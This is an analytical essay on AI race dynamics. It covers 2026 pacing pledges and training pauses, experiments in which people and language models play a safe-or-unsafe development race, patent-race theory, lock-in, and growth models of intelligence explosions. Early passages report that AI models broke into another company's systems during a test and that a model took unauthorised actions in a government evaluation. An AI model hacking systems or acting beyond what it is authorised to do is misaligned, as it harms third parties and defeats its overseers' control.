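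The assumption that a hidden model endangers nobody now looks doubtful. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 several OpenAI models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. If the danger in the example began when a firm built a model, a firm that cheated would take on the risk immediately but have to wait for the profits. Switching secretly to permanent racing would then be worth less than pacing at any hazard above 0.5, however long the lag. A profit-maximising firm may therefore be less tempted to race in secret than Fudenberg and Koh's result suggests, provided it recognises the danger of its own unreleased models.

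### Promises and pauses in 2026

Amodei made the September call for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). These endorsements and the January remarks are what one would expect if each company preferred to slow down as long as the others did.

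Companies with no intention of slowing down would also be expected to praise restraint, because in every model discussed here a firm gains when its rival holds back. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when he made the proposal, and questioned whether the industry should police itself. A rival could raise the same doubt about the leader's motives. A company gives up almost nothing by expressing public support, so such statements should do little to move rivals from one of Fudenberg and Koh's trust zones to another.

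Actual pauses are better evidence because a company gives something up by pausing. In August, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after incidents that included unauthorised actions by one of its models during a British government test. Each company had its own urgent problem to fix, so both might have paused even without any rivals. Nolan also quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

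On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Anthropic wanted to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, which makes the delay a clearer example of voluntary restraint than the summer pauses. Rivals may have learned of it up to four weeks after it began, and only because Anthropic told them.

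How much Anthropic gave up is much less clear. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly understates the effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, notes that Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The group expects a larger effect from another Anthropic experiment, waiting 14 days before using a new model for research on improving AI capabilities. If companies did this throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

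A rival that took Anthropic's announcement at face value would think the company had given up six weeks, while one that accepted the AI Futures Project's estimate would see only a few days' restraint to match. This disagreement can't arise in Fudenberg and Koh's models. In *Racing to Ruin* a firm has either stopped or not, and in the pacing model each firm has a single speed. A real company can stop one kind of work while speeding up another, so rivals might verify every fact about what it did and still disagree about whether it had paused.

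The delay doesn't yet test the theory, which makes predictions about how rivals respond. If other laboratories postponed comparable training runs after the announcement and resumed when Anthropic did, that would be informative. If none responds, they may see little danger, distrust Anthropic, fear a third competitor or consider the delay too small to matter, and the models give no way to tell which. The models also include only two players, whereas Anthropic has several American rivals as well as Chinese ones.

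Doubts about China's intentions divide even people who agree that AI development should slow down. In the November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, although he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. A Chinese official who read only the first part might reasonably conclude that American companies would never stop, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model that belief can keep a race going even if it is wrong. Lifland proposes that the United States pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume development, but only as fast as it needed to avoid losing. Under this plan the United States would stop first, which would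 take a good deal of trust if the stop were permanent. Because it could resume, it would risk only the part of its lead that it lost while waiting for China's answer.

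## How people and language models play an AI race in experiments

It is hard to tell whether the leading AI companies respond rationally to their rivals, because outsiders don't know exactly what each company stands to gain or lose. In an experiment, researchers set the payoffs, so they can compare people's choices with those of a rational player. Domingos and Han's *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* makes this comparison for an AI race between two companies. Players could see each other's progress, earnings and accumulated risk throughout, so any mistakes came from their reasoning rather than from hidden information about their rival.

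### A race for a two-pound prize

In each round, both players simultaneously chose either safe development, which moved their company one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Each choice also earned an immediate payoff, which depended on the rival's choice.

| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, so players never knew which round would be the last. Under this rule, a race lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever had gone further at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

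A winner who had made unsafe choices risked a setback, which meant losing everything it had earned, including the prize. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. With a cap of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had been unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40 percent chance of a setback. Losers kept their earnings from each round however unsafe they had been.

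Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and 340 finished. Their average age was about 28, and 44 percent of those analysed were South African. Everyone who finished received £2 plus a bonus that depended on the results. The 100-unit prize was worth £2.

### The predictions that failed

The researchers registered their hypotheses in May 2024, before collecting any data. They expected people to play more safely when the cap was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. But players chose unsafe development about 56 percent of the time in both versions, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 1 after correction for multiple comparisons). The researchers also expected people's general attitude to risk to predict how often they chose unsafe development. Before the race, each participant had picked one of six gambles, ranging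 from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. These choices did not significantly predict behaviour in the race.

The similarity between the two versions is surprising because the stakes were so different. Two players who always play safe can expect 59 units each, whatever the cap. Two who always play unsafe can expect 27 units each with a cap of 60 percent, but only 7 with a cap of 90 percent.

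After seeing these results, Domingos and Han added the version with a 10 percent cap. Unsafe play rose to 64 percent, significantly above the rates in the other two versions (p = 0.027 and p = 0.016), though one caption in the paper has the direction reversed. The danger may therefore have had some effect, but the three versions ran at different times and attracted different people. South Africans made up 69 percent of the players in the 10 percent version and 23 percent in the 60 percent version. The differences between versions are no longer significant in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

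### Responding to the rival

The data did not support Domingos and Han's main predictions, so they looked for other patterns. They label these analyses exploratory because patterns found this way are more likely to have arisen by chance. The analyses cover 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onward, when players had a previous move to respond to.

The clearest pattern is that players were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their rival had just made one. In a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an unsafe choice, the coefficient for the rival's unsafe choice is 0.863 (p < 0.001), which would raise a 50 percent chance of being unsafe to 70 percent. In a fuller model that lets the factors interact, the coefficient is 0.607 (p = 0.002) for players who had just been safe themselves, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 65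 percent.

Some of this association may come from differences between pairs. If two reckless people are paired, each one's unsafe moves will follow the other's even if neither is reacting to the other. The preregistered regression allows for this by giving each pair its own baseline. The coefficient then falls to 0.282, and the evidence for any effect is borderline (p = 0.057).

### Does falling behind make players less safe?

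The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is more mixed. The fuller model estimates how a lead affects unsafe play after each combination of previous moves. A negative number in the table means that players who were further ahead were less likely to play unsafely, as the title implies.

| Previous round | Effect of each step of lead on the log-odds of an unsafe choice |
|---|---|
| Both safe | −0.30 |
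| Player safe, rival unsafe | −0.08 |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | +0.17 |
| Both unsafe | +0.21 |

Only the first row clearly fits the title. If both players had just been safe, a player with a 50 percent chance of being unsafe when level would have a 43 percent chance when one step ahead and a 57 percent chance when one step behind. This effect is just significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the model leaves out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). Among players who had just been unsafe, the estimates are in the opposite direction, and the player's own last move makes a significant difference (p = 0.011). These cases are common, since players were unsafe in more than half of all decisions.

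Falling behind could still affect how safely people play. Unsafe moves are the only way to get ahead, so people who like taking risks tend to end up in front. This would make leaders look less safe than if chance had put them there. Researchers could separate the effect of position from that of risk appetite by starting some players ahead at random.

People who were unsafe in the first round were more likely to be unsafe later, with a coefficient of 0.291 (p < 0.05), or 0.217 (p < 0.1) in the fuller model. The first figure would raise a 50 percent chance of being unsafe to 57 percent. Again, the early choice may have influenced later ones, or it may only have revealed who was inclined to take risks.

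Together, these factors leave most of people's behaviour unexplained. Pham and colleagues' *Humans Are More Diverse*, to which Domingos and Han also contributed, reproduced the regression almost exactly and then trained a classifier on the same decisions. The classifier used both players' last moves, the gap between them, the cap and the round number, and it scored 54 percent on a measure where guessing scores 50.

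Domingos and Han suggest that policy should aim to reduce competitive pressure as well as individual risk. That may be good advice, but their experiment can't establish it, because every participant faced a rival under the same rules. They acknowledge this, and that their regressions show associations, not causes. A version of the experiment in which some participants developed the technology alone would show how much competition increases unsafe play.

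### Is it irrational to respond to a rival?

Copying a rival can be a good strategy, though people who do it may seem less rational than the players in a game-theoretic model. Domingos and Han analysed a game with four strategies. Always Safe, Always Unsafe and Conditionally Safe come from Han and colleagues' model. The fourth, Conditionally Antisocial Safe, copies the rival's last move as Conditionally Safe does, but starts unsafe.

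With a cap of 10 or 60 percent, both players start unsafe and stay unsafe in every equilibrium. With a cap of 90 percent, the only equilibrium is for both to be Conditionally Safe. Two such players never make an unsafe move, so each expects 59 units. If one switches to Always Unsafe, it wins the race but then has a 90 percent chance of losing everything, so it expects only 12 units.

Always Safe is never an equilibrium, because a rival can exploit it at little risk. In a nine-round race with a cap of 90 percent, a rival that is unsafe once and safe thereafter wins by half a step, with a 10 percent risk of a setback. Its expected payoff is about 99 units, compared with 59 if it is safe throughout.

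Becoming less safe after falling behind can also be rational in this game. Only winners face a setback, so a player with no chance of catching up can earn more in each round by being unsafe, without risking one. With a cap of 90 percent, losing can be better than winning. A Conditionally Safe player who meets an Always Unsafe one stays half a step behind and keeps about 17 units for certain, while the winner gets 12 on average. Because only winners face a setback, the game is a poor guide to races in which a laggard's system could also cause a disaster, or in which the leader's disaster would harm everyone.

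The equilibrium at 90 percent depends on limiting the players to four strategies. A player who knows that its rival is Conditionally Safe could instead play safe for four rounds and unsafe from the fifth, the first round that might be the last. The rival would copy the switch one round too late, so the player would always win by half a step and could expect about 64 units instead of 59. Two perfectly rational players might therefore find mutual safety harder to sustain than the four-strategy analysis implies.

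The stronger evidence of bounded rationality is that people responded so little to the danger. Domingos and Han also put the four strategies into an evolutionary model. When imitation is strong, the predictions that Pham and colleagues report from this model differ greatly from what people did.

| Cap on risk | Unsafe play predicted | Unsafe play by people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 98% | 56% |
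| 90% | 2% | 56% |

People were much safer than predicted at the lower levels of danger and much less safe at the highest. They had little reason to calculate carefully, though. With a cap of 90 percent, a player in an always-unsafe pair gave up about 52 units, or roughly £1, compared with one in an always-safe pair. A government or an AI company would have far more at stake and more time to think, but it would also have to estimate the danger, which these players could read on a screen.

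### Fitting the model to people

Domingos and Han had to make imitation very weak to bring the evolutionary model closer to the data. They lowered the intensity of selection, which sets how readily players copy success in the Fermi rule, from 2 to 0.01. At 0.01, a player who meets someone earning 50 units more copies that person 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if earnings had no influence. At 2, the player would almost certainly copy. The best fit also has players pick a strategy at random 5 percent of the time.

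This version reproduces the small difference in unsafe play between the two higher levels of danger and the larger difference between those and the lowest level. But matching three rates of unsafe play is an easy test for a model with this much noise. If people ignored payoffs and spread themselves evenly over the four strategies, exactly half of all moves would be unsafe, because each strategy has a mirror image that swaps safe and unsafe moves. The observed rates of 56 to 64 percent are not far from that. The fit is good evidence that people were inconsistent or differed from one another, but weak evidence that they used these four strategies.

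### Earlier experiments with patent races

Economists had already found that people in laboratory races respond less to incentives than theory predicts. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, tested a well-known model of patent races by Harris and Vickers, in which a firm's investment depends on its distance from the finish and from its rival. Competitors who were level invested more near the end, as predicted. But leaders invested no more than followers who weren't far behind, and the race didn't approach a monopoly as the gap widened. Zizzo concluded that the theory had only limited support.

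Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, studied races with several prizes and no fixed end. In theory, small changes in the parameters determined whether competition would last or one firm would become entrenched as the leader. People's strategies were far less sensitive to the parameters, and most races drifted towards an entrenched leader. Investment was highest when rivals were close. A quantal response version of Markov perfect equilibrium could explain this without assuming that people enjoyed beating each other, which suggests that players roughly understood their incentives but acted on them imprecisely.

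A more recent experiment found behaviour closer to the rational benchmark. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), 94 people played 470 races to accumulate 16 points of knowledge. In each round, players could invest 0, 1 or 2 points, and each gained an extra point if both invested. In equilibrium, players who are level invest 2 each. If one player is at least two points ahead, the leader invests 1 and the follower gives up.

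| Position | Average investment in longer races | Average investment in shorter races |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Ahead | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Behind | 0.84 | 0.96 |

People's choices followed the predicted order, but followers usually kept going when in theory they should have stopped, and leaders spent more than they needed to. Behaviour moved towards the equilibrium in the second half of each session, though competitors in a first race to superintelligence would have no such practice.

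Kassab and Xie assigned the starting positions in their patent race, so an initial lead did not reflect a player's earlier choices. Players who started ahead won about 95 percent of the time. Followers invested the least in this experiment, whereas Domingos and Han associate falling behind with more aggressive play. The rules can explain this difference, because a follower in the patent race pays for every extra step and gets nothing back after losing, while a follower in the AI race earns more from unsafe steps and bears the risk only after winning.

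### Why an early success can lead to another

*Best-of-Three Contest Experiments* (Mago, Sheremeta and Yates, 2012) describes an experiment in which 108 students played contests for a prize of 100 units, which went to the first player to win two rounds. Both players bid in each round and had to pay their bids whether they won or lost. A higher bid gave a better chance of winning. The researchers wanted to know whether the winner of the first round would bid more in the second, and why.

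A rational first-round winner has a reason to bid more than the loser in the second round, which is worth more to the winner because it needs only one more victory while the loser needs two. In the version with no extra reward for winning a single round, first-round winners bid 37 units on average in the second round and losers bid 28. A first success might also boost a player's confidence, so Mago and colleagues tested this in another version, with rewards and odds chosen to give both players equal reasons to bid in the second round. The gap almost disappeared, with winners bidding 24.4 and losers 23.3. Winning the second round also did not lead to significantly higher bids in the third, where the players were level again. The early momentum therefore came from incentives rather than confidence.

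Players still overbid. In the version with no reward for winning single rounds, they spent an average of 61 units per contest, compared with 32 in equilibrium. The excess shrank with practice but remained significant in the last five of 20 contests. Mago and colleagues discuss possible reasons, including errors, a wish to beat the opponent, and a reluctance to give up after spending money in earlier rounds. A model of rational players would have correctly predicted who bid more in this contest but underestimated how much money they wasted.

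In *How success breeds success*, Descamps, Ke and Page (2022) found a different source of momentum. Their participants competed at a task that required real effort, and the researchers used random variation in who succeeded early to identify the effect of early success. It raised the chance of succeeding later. But when they removed the strategic reasons for this effect one at a time, they found no evidence that unequal incentives were responsible. Players instead seemed to treat the first result as information about who was stronger.

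The two experiments' results may differ because players could learn about their relative skill in only one of them. In a bidding contest, everyone has the same ability to bid, so players learn nothing about skill from an early win. In a task that takes effort, people don't know how good they are compared with their opponent, and an early result gives them a clue. The resulting momentum depends on uncertainty about capability, and a lucky early win could produce it even if the two sides were equally strong.

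### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play Domingos and Han's game, each against a copy of itself. The table shows how often the models played unsafely in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices in rounds 1–5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
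| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | between 73% and 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

Several of these models were small and inexpensive, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all since released stronger ones, so the figures are weak evidence of how today's best models would play. But the models played too differently to be treated as one category when predicting a race. Someone who simulated the race with GPT-5-nano would conclude that competitors are naturally cautious, the opposite of what they would conclude from using a Gemini model.

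A model can also match the human average without behaving like a person. GPT-5.4-nano came within two percentage points of people's overall rate, but its rival's last move accounted for only 7 percent of the information that a classifier used to predict its choices, compared with 48 percent for people. Claude Sonnet 5 was much safer than people, but its rival's last move accounted for 51 percent of that information, close to the human share.

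Individual models also covered a narrower range of behaviour than people did. Pham and colleagues used a clustering method to sort the first five rounds of each player's race into eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among the people. Three patterns covered 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's races, and two covered all of Claude Opus 5's. GPT-5.4-nano was more varied, and half of its races fitted no common pattern. Playing against a copy of itself probably narrows a model's range, because a cautious model never meets a reckless opponent, whereas the people played against strangers. A simulation with several different models would avoid that problem, but it would still draw on only a handful of models, while the human sample included hundreds of people.

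The models also differed in how they reacted to danger. The next table compares rates of unsafe play for the five models with published figures at each level of danger with the rates for people. The models' rates cover the whole race and are based on ten races per cell, while people's rates cover the second round on.

| Player | Cap of 10% | Cap of 60% | Cap of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
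| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5's choices changed most with the cap. It was unsafe in nearly every decision at 10 percent and in almost none at 90 percent. Its overall unsafe rate of 33 percent suggests that it was nearly always safe at 60 percent too. With a 60 percent cap, both players are unsafe in the four-strategy equilibrium and expect 27 units each, while two players who stay safe can expect 59 each. Two copies of Opus 5 would therefore earn more than two players in equilibrium, though a rival with a different strategy might exploit their safe choices.

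Instructions could override any of these tendencies. When Pham and colleagues changed the description of a company's executive from very risk-averse to very risk-seeking, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The attitude to risk that people showed before the race had almost no correlation with their unsafe play (r = −0.015). The personalities that a designer gives to simulated leaders may thus determine much of the outcome.

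A plausible sequence of moves doesn't prove that a model has understood the game, either. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model not among the seven.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Recalling the rules | 97.4% |
| Looking up the payoff from one round | 100% |
| Reconstructing the current state of the race | 37.0% |
| Working out the next state | 22.2% |
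| Calculating an expected payoff | 16.7% |

The small model got the rules right but usually failed to work out the players' positions. A player that often can't tell when it is behind can't respond sensibly to falling behind. The model's behaviour also changed with the story used to present the game. Under identical rules, it never played unsafely when the story was about a technology race, but it did so up to about a third of the time with other stories. More capable models may well track the race without difficulty, but Pham and colleagues didn't test this in the seven models they compared, so their results can't separate a model's strategy from its mistakes.

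## Do early leads and early choices decide the outcome?

Amodei has argued that because AI systems can help to build better ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Whitfill and Wu (2025) quote this remark in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* and ask whether a shortage of computing power would hinder this. In Kassab and Xie's laboratory patent race, players who started ahead nearly always won. But early leaders can also lose. Sony had the American home video recorder market almost to itself for nearly two years, and a rival format overtook it within months of going on sale there.

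People who say that history will decide the AI race may have different mechanisms in mind. One is increasing returns, where being ahead helps a competitor advance faster, so a small lead grows. Another is a threshold beyond which an option closes. For example, a developer that has published a model's weights can't withdraw them, whatever its lead. Early events can also shape expectations. In the middle band of Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, firms race or pace depending on what they expect of each other, so one broken promise could start a race without changing anyone's capabilities or payoffs.

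The remedies also differ. A credible public commitment might change bad expectations very quickly, but it would do little for a laggard whose rival is improving twice as fast, and it could not recover model weights that have already been published.

### Typewriters and video recorders

The modern debate about path dependence began with consumer technologies. Arthur (1989) showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that chance events can lock an economy into an inferior technology if each technology improves as more people adopt it. In one example, the first person to adopt technology A gets a payoff of 10, while the first to adopt B would get 4. B improves faster and is the better choice once it has more than thirty users. But the first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody ever tries B.

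The most famous case is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes it as the wrong standard. Few people learned the rival Dvorak layout because Dvorak machines were hard to find, and the machines stayed rare because so few people could type on them. David repeated a claim that typists who switched would recover the cost of retraining within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, reply that lasting effects of early choices are everywhere and usually harmless. A child who parts their hair on the left may do so for life and lose nothing by it. Other early choices turn out badly for reasons nobody could have known at the time. Liebowitz and Margolis count an outcome as a market failure only if people could have known better and had a workable alternative. They think this is rare, because anyone who knows of a better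 technology can buy the rights to it, pay the first users to adopt it and profit from later ones. They also consider the evidence against QWERTY highly problematic. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, used probability theory and electronic searches to examine the keyboard's origins and strongly supported David and Arthur.

Video recorders fit Liebowitz and Margolis's view better. Sony launched Betamax in April 1975. JVC chose a larger cassette for its VHS format, which allowed longer recordings at the same quality. When RCA began selling four-hour VHS machines in the United States in 1977, Betamax could record for only two hours. Customers cared more about playing time than about a compact cassette, and Betamax lost despite its head start.

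Liebowitz and Margolis's argument about Arthur's example is less convincing. They point out that everyone choosing B is an equilibrium if everyone knows the payoffs and expects many users. But if each user's payoff depends on the final number of users, everyone choosing A is also an equilibrium. Someone who expects a hundred others to choose A would get about 4 by choosing B alone, and more than 10 by joining them. People with full information can therefore still not know which equilibrium to expect, and Arthur notes that rational expectations can even make lock-in worse. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, argues that historical experience gives people consistent expectations, which let them coordinate without central direction.

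The market remedy also works poorly for an AI race. The owner of a better video format can subsidise early buyers and recover the cost from later ones. Nobody owns mutual restraint, so nobody could recover the cost of subsidising it by charging those who benefit when a disaster is avoided. A government could coordinate the firms instead. If it knew that two firms would both prefer to pace themselves and could cheaply have arranged this, their race would be an avoidable error of the kind that Liebowitz and Margolis consider rare.

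### When a small lead makes the follower give up

In some models of patent races, even a tiny lead settles the outcome. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models a patent that is worth pursuing for one firm, but not for two if both persist until one succeeds. The longer a firm has worked on the problem, the better its chance of solving it at any moment. A firm that drops out can't return.

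The firm that started first will also be the first to reach the point where continuing is worthwhile even against a rival that won't quit. After that it will never quit, so the second firm will have to. The second firm can foresee this, so it quits immediately, even if it started only a day later and would have had nearly an even chance of winning.

This reasoning holds only if the follower cannot overtake the leader. If the patent requires a preliminary discovery, a less experienced firm may make that discovery first by luck, and the former leader may then quit. Firms that are close together may therefore both compete, but a follower too far behind still gives up.

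Hidden progress has a similar effect. In another version of the model, each firm can advance one or two steps at a time, and sees its rival's latest move only after making its own. Suppose the prize is worth 100, one step costs 10 and two steps cost 30. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If the leader were sure the follower would quit, it would take only one step, and the follower could then draw level by taking two. In equilibrium, each firm therefore chooses at random. The follower quits 60 percent of the time, and the leader takes one step 60 percent of the time. The follower draws level in 24 percent of races and, because ties are decided by chance, wins 12 percent.

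In this version, a follower two steps behind always quits. As the delay in seeing a rival's progress shrinks to zero, a follower quits however small the gap. Better monitoring can therefore make an early lead more decisive. That might make an AI race safer, because the leader in this model returns to the cheap, slow pace once its rival has left.

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, find that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and that competition affects the winner only in the first stage, if at all. Their *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) adds uncertainty about the results of research. An early lead helps in this model but does not end the race. The leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder as the gap closes.

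Chinese AI developers have stayed in the race although most estimates put them several months behind. Patent-race theory can explain this in several ways. The second-best model can still earn money, which an unsuccessful patent application can't. Companies also hide much of their progress, and new methods sometimes let a follower jump ahead. Followers would have more reason to give up if the cost of staying in the race kept rising and the winner could expect to take everything.

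### How a 10 percent lead can fade or explode

A simple equation captures the dispute about increasing returns. Let a developer's capability, $A$, grow at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{\theta}.$$

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes this as a common way to model AI that improves AI, but calls the exponent $r$. If $\theta$ is 1, doubling capability doubles the speed of progress. If $\theta$ is below 1, doubling capability less than doubles the speed, and if it is above 1, the speed more than doubles.

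Suppose two developers follow the same rule independently, and one starts at 1.1 while the other starts at 1.0.

| Exponent | Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.10 |
| ½ | 10 | 36.6 | 36.0 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 10 | 24,229 | 22,026 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 |

With an exponent of 2, capability at time $t$ is $1/(1/A_0 - t)$, where $A_0$ is the starting level. The leader's capability would become infinite at time 0.91 and the follower's at time 1. Infinite capability is impossible, so the equation must fail before then, but it could hold for long enough that a 10 percent lead becomes overwhelming.

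The gap in time, by contrast, stays constant. The follower reaches each level a fixed time after the leader. This delay is 0.098 units of time with an exponent of ½, 0.095 with an exponent of 1 and 0.091 with an exponent of 2. News that Chinese models are still eight months behind is therefore compatible with a lead in level that is fading, holding steady or growing explosively.

The delay matters most when the first developer to reach some threshold of capability can permanently shut out its rivals. That developer only needs the delay to be longer than the time it takes to do so, and its lead doesn't have to grow. With a delay of eight months, a leader that needed six could succeed even with an exponent of ½.

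A lasting difference in resources can produce a lasting lead, regardless of who started ahead. If the exponent is ½ and one country always puts twice as much into research, doubling the right side of its equation, its capability will eventually be four times its rival's. American restrictions on chip exports to China could preserve a lead in this way. The lead would last only as long as the difference in resources, whereas with an exponent of 2 a brief advantage could have permanent effects.

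### Why the explosive case may be slower

Ord argues that the equation makes explosions look too easy because it treats progress as continuous. An AI system needs time to design, train and test its successor. Ord calls this the generation time, and proves that capability can't become infinite by a fixed date unless the generation time falls towards zero fast enough.

A lead can still widen if the generation time is fixed. Suppose the leader starts at a capability of 1.1 and the follower at 1, and each system builds a successor whose capability is its own plus its own square. The leader's first successor is then at $1.1 + 1.21 = 2.31$. After four generations, the leader is at about 4,437 and the follower is at 1,806, so the 10 percent lead has grown to a factor of about 2.5. This would take two years if each generation took six months, which would give governments and rivals time to respond,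 but only about a month if each took a week.

Ord's estimates of generation time range from decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology, to months for better pretraining, to seconds for changes to the software around a model. The fastest loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly. Progress might accelerate while machines take over from human researchers, settle into fast exponential growth once the generation time stops falling, and then level off at some ceiling. A lead would widen in the first phase, hold steady in the second and shrink in the third, unless the leader had already used it to close off its rivals' options.

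Bottlenecks can also cut a growth spurt short. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) considers a training method with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. If each part uses half of the computing power, improving one until it needs none only doubles overall efficiency. A leader that had exhausted the easy improvements would have to wait for progress on the part AI can't improve, and its rivals could catch up.

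### Copying the leader

The developers in the table above learn nothing from each other, and Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) makes a similar assumption about whole economies. Once AI can do all kinds of work, a country can turn its output into more AI labour, and the larger economy may grow faster and faster until it produces more than 99 percent of world output.

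Trade weakens this argument. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if the rest of the world traded as a single bloc, it would outgrow the United States. To avoid this, a leading country or alliance would need more than half of world output, which Forethought considers plausible. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise could take the United States to about 70 percent.

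Forethought finds the objection about copying more serious. The leader has to make each discovery, while the laggard can imitate it, as Japan and China did with foreign technologies in the twentieth century. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made it much easier to build similar systems, even though OpenAI didn't release the model's weights. Anyone who buys access to a model can also train another one on its outputs, a technique called distillation.

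A small addition to the growth equation shows how copying and increasing returns interact. Let the leader's capability, $A$, grow at rate $A^2$ as before, but let the follower's capability, $B$, also grow by copying:

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = B^2 + c(A-B).$$

Here $c$ is the ease of copying. The leader's percentage growth rate is $A$, and the follower's is $B + c(A-B)/B$. The follower grows faster than the leader when $B$ is below $c$ and slower when $B$ is above it. The table again starts with $A = 1.1$ and $B = 1.0$, and sets $c = 3$.

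| Follower's capability | Lead without copying | Lead with copying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.38 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.07 |
| 100 | Never reached before the leader's capability becomes infinite | 2.0 |

Copying keeps the lead small for a long time, but the lead starts to grow again once each developer's own research matters more than what it can copy from others. Years of successful catch-up therefore wouldn't rule out an overwhelming lead later.

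People disagree about whether copying gets harder as AI improves. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks and spying will stop once AI systems do the research, because no human will know the secrets. In that case $c$ would fall just as increasing returns began. The commenter also expects a more advanced AI developer to be much harder to hack.

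Forethought expects a good deal of copying to continue. An American company that wants to profit from its AI will have to sell it abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. If German workers use American AI to build better robots, those robots and the machines that make them will be in Germany. Competing American companies would struggle to turn such customers away. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A government that wanted to maximise its own country's income would have little reason to make that effort.

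### Is AI research accelerating itself?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI is to self-sustaining acceleration, in which capabilities would improve faster and faster even if the number of researchers and supply of chips stopped growing. Such acceleration roughly corresponds to an exponent above 1. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

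A one-unit gain on the index requires about 15 percent more algorithmic efficiency, which lets developers get more capability from the same computing power. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled each year, so 15 percent more effort eventually raises efficiency by about 15 percent. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a one-unit gain makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that, since coding agents arrived, a one-unit gain has made research 9 percent more productive, about 60 percent of what is needed.

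That result favours catch-up for now, since an exponent below 1 would make a lead fade between developers with equal resources. But the estimate is sensitive to its inputs. Another study they cite puts the growth of algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, which AI has already passed. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

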